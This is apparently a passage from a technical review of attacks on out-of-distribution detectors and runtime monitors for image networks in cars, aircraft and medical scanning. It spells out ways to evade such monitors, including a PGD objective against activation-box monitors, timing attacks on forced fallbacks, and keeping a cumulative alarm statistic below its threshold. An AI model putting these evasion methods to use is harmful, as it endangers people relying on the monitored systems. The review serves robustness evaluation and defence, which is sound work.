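Tests by rivals can also be unreliable, because a team that wants its new method to look good has little reason to train the older ones well. If a retrained network fails, the cause may be poor training rather than the method. Attacking the weights that the original designers released avoids this problem, so the results for the released ATOM and ACET networks are particularly strong evidence.

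### RODEO, AROS and the differential equation

No outside group appears to have published an attack on either RODEO or AROS. Their own designers tested them with longer PGD attacks than most, and with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search.

RODEO's results are some evidence that those attacks worked. RODEO is an adversarially trained classifier with an extra class, a design that doesn't particularly obstruct the gradients an attack uses. The attack reduced its CIFAR-10 detector to an AUC of 37.8 on CIFAR-100, well below the 50 expected from guessing, and AutoAttack gave nearly the same results as PGD. RODEO's higher scores on easier outliers may still overstate its robustness, but nothing in its design suggests that they are badly wrong.

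AROS's robustness claim is more doubtful. Its AUC of 80.1 on the same task depends mostly on its differential equation, which may remove both the perturbation and the signal an attacker needs.

The equation $dz/dt = z - z^3$ shows the difficulty in one dimension. It has stable points at −1, representing outliers, and 1, representing familiar inputs. Trajectories that start below 0 approach −1, and those that start above 0 approach 1. The table gives the position at t = 5, the time at which AROS reads its result.

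| Starting point | Position at t = 5 |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.99999 |
| −0.4 | −0.99988 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 |

The detector's score is almost flat until the attack succeeds. An attacker who moves an outlier's features from −0.8 to −0.4 covers half the distance to the boundary but changes the score by only about 0.0001. A little past the boundary, the detector accepts the outlier.

Small gradients alone don't stop PGD, because it uses only their signs. In exact arithmetic, PGD would still move in the right direction in this example. But a computer solves the equation in finite steps, and the numerical errors can be larger than the remaining signal. With many features, disturbances in different directions also shrink at different rates. Those that shrink most slowly dominate the gradient, and their directions may not lead to the nearest boundary.

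The published ablation doesn't settle whether AROS removes the perturbations or hides them from the attacker. Without the stability terms, the AUC under attack was 17.6, so small pixel changes can evidently move the features far enough to fool a version of the detector. Three further attacks would be informative:

- Take the images that fooled the version without stability terms and continue the attack on the full AROS from there.
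- Ignore the equation at first and pull an outlier's features towards those of a familiar image, as Fort did with the Mahalanobis score. Then run the result through the whole detector.
- Compute gradients with the equation stopped early, for example at t = 0.5, while the features still differ clearly, and judge success by the output at t = 5.

AutoAttack lowered AROS's AUC only to between 76 and 79. This is evidence against the crudest kind of gradient masking, because part of AutoAttack needs no gradients. But a search that compares scores also gets little information where the score is nearly constant. AROS may be as robust as Mirzaei and Mathis report, but until someone else attacks it in these ways, their figure of 80.1 is an upper bound. It is also surprisingly high compared with other two-sided results on near outliers.

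### What could break a certificate

A correct certificate can still fail in practice if its assumptions don't match how people use the detector.

The radius is the easiest assumption to change. The table gives ProoD's results at both radii, from the tests by Meinke and colleagues.

| Familiar set | Outliers | Guaranteed, 0.01 | Guaranteed, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 46.1 | 39.2 | 41.0 |
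| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 58.3 | 50.2 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 57.5 | 42.8 | 45.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 67.4 | 57.0 | 59.4 |

The guaranteed AUCs fall at this radius but stay well above zero, and the attacks still come close to them. The retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 1.3 on CIFAR-100. ProoD's guaranteed AUC of 39.2 is much better, but still worse than guessing. GOOD80's guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 fell from 47.1 to 37.5, while the attack left an AUC of 51.6, so its true worst case is less certain and could lie anywhere between 37.5 and 51.6.

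Larger attack radii can also reverse a ranking. At a radius of 0.01, the ACET network that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained looked much more robust than GOOD80 on CIFAR-100 outliers, with an AUC under attack of 74.5 compared with 48.2. At 0.03, ACET's AUC was 34.5 and GOOD80's was 36.0, and GOOD80 also had a guaranteed AUC of 32.6.

A certificate for one norm can guarantee very little under another. An attacker with an l2 limit can put the entire change into a single pixel value, so a certificate for an l-infinity radius of 0.01 guarantees robustness only up to an l2 radius of 0.01. Changing one value by 0.02 produces an image that looks the same to any person but that the certificate doesn't cover.

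The average guarantee also varies with the kind of outlier and with the outliers used in training. ProoD's guaranteed AUC for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 0.01 ranges from 35.0 on uniform noise to 82.2 on cropped LSUN scenes. When Meinke and colleagues trained with 80 Million Tiny Images instead of OpenImages, the guarantee rose from 38.2 to 55.8 on smooth noise but fell from 58.3 to 47.6 on classrooms. An operator who doesn't know which outliers will appear therefore can't tell which network would have the better guarantee.

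Numerical error is a smaller concern. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. A strict certificate would round each upper bound up and each lower bound down. For ProoD's discriminator alone, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and smooth noise attacked at 8/255, the AUC under attack is 20.8, below the guaranteed AUC of 20.9. This would be impossible if both figures were exact and referred to the same images. Rounding or a difference in the noise images could explain the 0.1 discrepancy, which has no practical importance.

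Rounding matters more when it creates ties. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, a ten-class softmax gives a confidence of exactly 1 once one logit leads the others by about 20. The usual AUC formula counts a tie as half a success. If an attack raised every outlier to a confidence of 1 and 60% of familiar images also had that confidence, the AUC would be 30%, even though no familiar image scores higher than any outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore propose a conservative AUC that gives ties no credit, which would be 0 here. They had seen networks where rounding made the confidences indistinguishable, although the two versions of the AUC agree for the networks in their paper.

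### What a credible evaluation reports

An evaluation should first show that its attack works. A simple check is to remove the limit on the perturbation, which should reduce the AUC with attacked outliers to almost zero. Reporting how often the gradient was exactly zero at the starting point would also help, since an AUC based on many such images may reflect gradient masking.

An evaluation should attack the detector's final score from different starting points, try adversarial images made against other networks, and include at least one method that doesn't use gradients. It should count the worst result for each image. If the detector has an unusual component, such as a differential equation or random noise, the evaluation also needs an attack that works around it. The attack on a new defence should be at least as strong as the attacks on its competitors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did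 this by attacking their new defence, ATD, with 100 steps and most other detectors with ten.

A robustness test must also run the detector as it would run in deployment, where it may receive one image at a time. OpenGAN's published procedure scores images with the network in training mode, so each score depends on the other images in the batch. Azizmalayeri and colleagues followed that procedure for OpenGAN but ran ATD in test mode, because training mode can leak information between images in the same batch.

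Several results belong next to the AUC under attack:

- the clean AUC and the classifier's accuracy, because a detector can gain robustness by losing either;
- separate figures for attacks on outliers, on familiar images and on both;
- FPR95 as well as AUC;
- each outlier set on its own, including unseen images of the kind used in training;
- the guaranteed AUC, if the method has one, at the same radius and on the same images.

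Small differences between detectors are hard to interpret without error estimates. Meinke and colleagues attacked only 300 outliers from LSUN classrooms. The AUC averages one number between 0 and 1 for each outlier, so a sample of 300 gives a standard error of up to 2.9 points. Results also vary between training runs. Over five runs, the AUC of their outlier-exposed network on attacked classrooms averaged 16.7, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Some training runs of ATOM and ACET produced almost no robustness, so a single run is very weak evidence about either method.

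Designers of a defence should release the trained weights and the attack code. Meinke and colleagues could refute the claims for ATOM and ACET directly because the networks were public. Releasing the attacked images would also help, since others could start from them when attacking later defences.

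## What do these attacks mean for runtime monitors in vehicles, aircraft and medicine?

A runtime monitor checks a perception network's inputs, internal activations or outputs while the system is in use. When something looks wrong, it triggers a fallback, such as braking or handing control to a human. An out-of-distribution detector is one kind of runtime monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), distinguishes it from monitors that check the operating conditions and those that look for anomalies in the network's internal states or outputs. They tested all three kinds on a network that finds the runway during landing. The categories overlap, since feature-based out-of-distribution detectors such as the Mahalanobis score also use internal states.

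### Missed obstacles and forced stops

Suppose a car's network has no class for a mattress lying on the road. If an attacker gets the monitor to accept the mattress, the car may drive into it, while getting the monitor to reject an empty road makes the car brake for no reason. A needless stop is usually less harmful than a collision, but hard braking in fast traffic can cause one. Even without an attacker, monitors can intervene needlessly, which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts as a loss of availability to be weighed against the gain in safety.

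The danger of a forced fallback also depends on whether a safe one exists at that moment. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. The simulation tested darkness and motion blur, but no attacker. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which is safe as long as the aircraft stops within 6 metres of the centre line. An aircraft seconds from touchdown can't just stop, so a forced fallback is more dangerous then, and an attacker can time the attack for that moment.

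In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) deliberately forced a fallback in a different safeguard, a certifier. For each input, a certifier tries to prove that no small perturbation could change the network's answer, and the system abstains if the proof fails. They planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that the attacker later adds to an input. Adding 1% poisoned data during training cut certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. The proofs stayed valid, but the system would have needed its fallback for most inputs carrying the trigger. An attacker can force fallbacks from an out-of-distribution detector without a backdoor, because small perturbations of familiar images can lower their scores.

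*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) reports a physical test in which an attack caused a real vehicle to make an emergency stop and, separately, to collide with an obstacle. The attackers had hidden malware in the vehicle's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and activated it with a light signal from about 30 metres away. Cutting off the sensor's data caused the emergency stop, which looked like an ordinary fault. Hiding the obstacle from the sensor caused the collision, even though the vehicle ran unmodified production software and combined several sensors. The attack needs access to the LiDAR before deployment. It did not target an out-of-distribution monitor, so the test shows the consequences of a successful deception but not how easily an attacker could fool such a monitor.

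### Stored activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed a monitor based on which neurons are active. After training, they run the training images through the network again and look at one layer near the output. Each ReLU unit counts as 1 if its value is positive and 0 otherwise, so a layer of 40 units gives a string of 40 bits. The monitor stores the strings of all correctly classified training images, separately for each class. It raises a warning if a new image's string isn't in the set for the predicted class.

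Requiring an exact match would be too strict, so the monitor also accepts strings that differ from a stored one in up to γ bits. The table gives results on ordinary test images of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of these images. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Bits allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged although correctly classified | Share of errors flagged |
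|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 6.8% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 1.6% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 0.4% | 16% |

Allowing two bits to differ removes most false alarms, but the monitor then misses five errors in six. This tolerance also gives an attacker more targets, because the monitor accepts another 820 strings for each 40-bit string it stores. For traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop sign, using a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. The monitor flagged 33% of the images with no tolerance and 4.6% with three bits of tolerance. They also tried the method on a network that picks out the car ahead on a motorway, but give no detection rates. None of these tests used attacked images.

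### Boxes around activations

The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) stores ranges of values instead of bits. For each class, it records the lowest and highest value that each neuron took on correctly classified training images. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. In a small example with two neurons, one class has the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. Henzinger and colleagues usually group each class's activations into clusters and draw a separate box around each cluster, which leaves less empty space inside the boxes. The monitor accepts an input if the activations it produces lie inside a box of the predicted class. Checking an image takes less than a millisecond.

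Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021), in *Hack The Box*, attacked this monitor in both directions, making it reject inputs it had accepted and accept inputs it had rejected. They had full access to the network and the boxes, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip the monitor's verdict without changing the predicted class. The networks were small and included handwritten-digit classifiers trained on two or three digits, with the remaining digits as outliers. The monitor outputs only yes or no, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow. Two local solvers failed on the digit images, but a global solver called SHGO found attacks within minutes that left the digits recognisable.

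In another test, they used standard attacks on a classifier of all ten digits. At most 100 images fooled the classifier, and most of those also passed the monitor. A single-step attack with an added SHGO search succeeded on all 300 images tested. They dropped a constraint on the predicted label for that search, so the classifier may have gone back to labelling some of the 300 correctly. They also don't report the average size of the changes, which makes the results hard to compare with those at a fixed radius.

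An attacker who knows the boxes doesn't need a yes-or-no search. If $v_j$ is the value of neuron $j$ and $[l_j,u_j]$ its range, the attacker can use PGD to minimise

$$\sum_j \max\{0,\; l_j - v_j(x+\delta),\; v_j(x+\delta) - u_j\}$$

which is zero exactly when all values lie inside the box. An outlier with activations (0.10, 0.35) in the small example gives 0.06, because only the first value is outside its range. PGD could then lower that value while a second term in the objective keeps the predicted class.

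The same formula suggests that an attacker can cause a false alarm more easily than get an outlier accepted, because a single neuron outside its range raises an alarm, while acceptance requires every neuron to be in range. Enlarging the boxes makes false alarms harder to cause but outliers easier to get accepted. In one digit experiment, Henzinger and colleagues would have needed boxes 9% larger to avoid all false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) enlarges the stored ranges using worst-case bounds around the training inputs, so that slightly altered training images can't raise an alarm. This protects against forced fallbacks near the training data, but not against outliers altered to be accepted.

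### An autoencoder monitor for emergency braking

A vehicle receives a stream of frames, and Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a monitor that uses this. It watches the camera images that a braking system relies on to estimate the distance to the car ahead. For each frame, it works as follows:

1. A variational autoencoder produces ten slightly different reconstructions of the frame.
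2. Each reconstruction gets a p-value $p_k$, the share of 2,040 held-out training-type images with a reconstruction error at least as large.
3. The monitor combines the ten p-values into a number that is large when many of them are small:
$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{10} \epsilon\,p_k^{\,\epsilon-1}\,d\epsilon$$
4. It adds up the evidence over time with $S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta)$ and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold τ.

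They tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. The outliers were frames with heavier rain than in training, which caused distance errors of up to 11 metres in one run and a collision. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, the monitor caught all 92 episodes with heavy rain and raised no false alarm in the other 108. The alarm came an average of 0.93 seconds after the rain exceeded the training range. A car still travelling at 95 km/h covers about 25 metres in that time.

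The absence of alarms in 108 episodes is weaker evidence than it looks. If each episode lasts about seven seconds, like the one described in detail, the total is only about 13 minutes of driving. The result is also compatible with a true alarm rate of up to 2.7% per episode.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested attacks on a different simulated system, a network that steers directly from camera images. The attacker painted two black lines on the road, positioned to steer the car off course. The car crashed in 69 of 105 episodes, and the monitor flagged all 105. But the lines were designed to fool the steering network, without regard to the monitor. Cai and Koutsoukos report no false-alarm rate for this system, and they leave open whether an attacker could fool both the network and the monitor at once.

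An attacker might evade the alarm by limiting how fast the running total grows. If the attacker keeps $\log M_t$ at 6, the total never grows and the alarm never sounds. At 16, the total grows by ten per frame, which leaves 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds at the braking system's frame rate, before the alarm. The attacker therefore doesn't have to make every frame look perfectly familiar. The running total also makes it harder to force a stop, because one odd frame may not be enough to trigger the alarm.

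### Unknown objects in segmented road scenes

Driving systems often use semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. A monitor for such a network should mark the pixels of unknown objects, and *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys methods for this, mainly for obstacles on the road. A common benchmark, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), has 100 real photographs with every unknown object marked. In a second task, the detector must find every obstacle on the road, known or unknown, because the boundary between classes such as "car" and "van" can be unclear. Neither task tests the detector against adversarial attacks.

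*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) tests whether its detector detects two attacks on a network that segments road scenes, using 500 images from one driving dataset and 1,000 from another. The detector generates a new image from the network's predicted class map and compares it with the original, because mislabelled objects tend to look different in the generated image. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) similarly assumes an attacker who knows the segmentation network but not the detector, so neither paper tests an attack aimed at the detector itself.

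No published attack appears to directly make a road-obstacle detector overlook an unknown object. The closest result is in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), which perturbed images to make a segmentation network more certain. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually "background", lowered the uncertainty at each pixel. Pushing pixels towards a wrong label in general changed much of the map but lowered uncertainty less. On a road, the equivalent of the first attack would be to make the network confidently label a mattress as road surface, which would leave an uncertainty-based monitor with no basis for flagging it. The experiment didn't involve a road-obstacle detector, so it is unknown how small a perturbation would be enough to fool one.

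### Medical scans

The evidence in medicine mostly concerns familiar scans that someone has altered to change the diagnosis. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found such attacks easier to make than attacks on ordinary photographs, but also easier to detect. Simple detectors that used the network's features reached an AUC above 98% against all four attacks on three sets of medical images. The attacks altered areas far outside the diseased regions, which gave the images unusual features.

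An ordinary attack on a medical image can alter the diagnosis by changing each pixel by at most one grey level, but it also moves the image's features to extreme positions, which makes the attack easier to detect. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) adds a term to the attack that keeps the features close to those of normal images at every layer. This attack requires full access to the network, but it got past the leading detectors with changes still too small to notice. Carlini and Wagner had already found the same weakness with photographs.

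For scans, the perturbation ball describes fairly realistically what an attacker can do, because a scan is a file and someone with access to the hospital's network could edit each pixel. That person could also replace the whole scan with another genuine one, and a monitor that accepts any genuine scan wouldn't detect the swap. Protecting the files, for instance with digital signatures, would stop both attacks.

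### Printed patches and real cameras

A roadside attacker can place a printed, patterned patch in a camera's view but can't set individual pixels, and distance, lighting and the camera all change how the patch appears. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) placed printed patches in a desert and photographed them from above. The patches were entirely ineffective, although they work when pasted into images digitally. They conclude that the real-world threat may be overstated, but this may not hold for road vehicles, because a patch on the car ahead covers many more pixels than one seen from the air.

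Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, attacked the perception network that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They tested the attack in simulation and with a real car behind a mock vehicle. The existing safety mechanisms did not prevent the attack, but they didn't include an out-of-distribution monitor.

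Patches can be hard for runtime monitors to detect. *PatchBackdoor* (2023) describes an attack that keeps a patch permanently in the camera's view, which makes the network respond to a later trigger. It tested whether four detectors, including the confidence score, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, could tell images with the patch from normal ones. The detectors had difficulty, but the test used CIFAR-10 images with a digital patch seven pixels wide. *Out-of-Distribution Data* mentions a benchmark of outliers with physical patches, which is more relevant to whether a patch could make a monitor accept an unknown object.

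### What a moving system changes

*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) fed the output of attacked object detectors into a driving evaluation and found that detection precision does not always predict driving safety. For example, missing a parked car far from the planned path may change nothing, while a brief error about the car ahead can cause a crash. A monitor's AUC on single images likewise does not account for which errors make driving unsafe.

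The usual threshold is also far too strict for a vehicle. It rejects 5% of familiar images, which at 20 frames per second would mean one false alarm every second if the frames were independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the alarms would come in bursts, but the car would still be undrivable. An operator can lower the threshold, which lets more attacked outliers through than FPR95 suggests, or wait for evidence from several frames, which delays the alarm.

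A monitor that waits for evidence to accumulate before raising an alarm, like that of Cai and Koutsoukos, may also miss intermittent attacks, because the evidence could fall again during the clean frames. *AD²* (2026) simulated attacks on self-driving networks in CARLA and found that perturbing only some of the frames was enough to degrade driving significantly. *AD²* also proposes its own detector, but tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it. The attacks it considers reach the camera through sound or electromagnetic waves. It argues that fooling the detector as well would require patterns too precise to produce reliably this way, but nobody has tested that argument on a real vehicle.

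Defences must also run in the time between frames. Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor takes 37 milliseconds with ten reconstructions, which is within the 50 milliseconds between the braking system's frames. With 20 reconstructions it takes 75 milliseconds, which is too slow, although they describe the method as fast enough for real time. A simpler version, which measures how far each frame's features lie from a central point, takes about 2 milliseconds.

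The monitor and the braking network also share hardware, so more computing time for one leaves less for the other, as Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) point out in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*. They reduced the estimated risk by 42.3% with the same resources by choosing the monitor's and the network's settings together. They didn't consider attacks, but defences that score 25 noisy copies of each frame or run a diffusion model would compete for the same hardware.

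### Safety guidance and deliberate attack

Vehicle standards treat accidents and attacks separately. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component failing, such as when a perception network misjudges an unfamiliar obstacle. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety work to AI components in road vehicles. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants should monitor whether a system stays within its intended operating conditions and meet separate objectives for information security.

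An attacked outlier is both a safety problem and a security problem. A safety team may test the monitor with unfamiliar but unaltered objects, while a security team concentrates on access to the vehicle's computers and sensors. Both teams could do their jobs well without anyone running an attack on the monitor's score. The published experiments described above offer little help, because none of them attacks an out-of-distribution monitor on a deployed vehicle, aircraft or hospital system.
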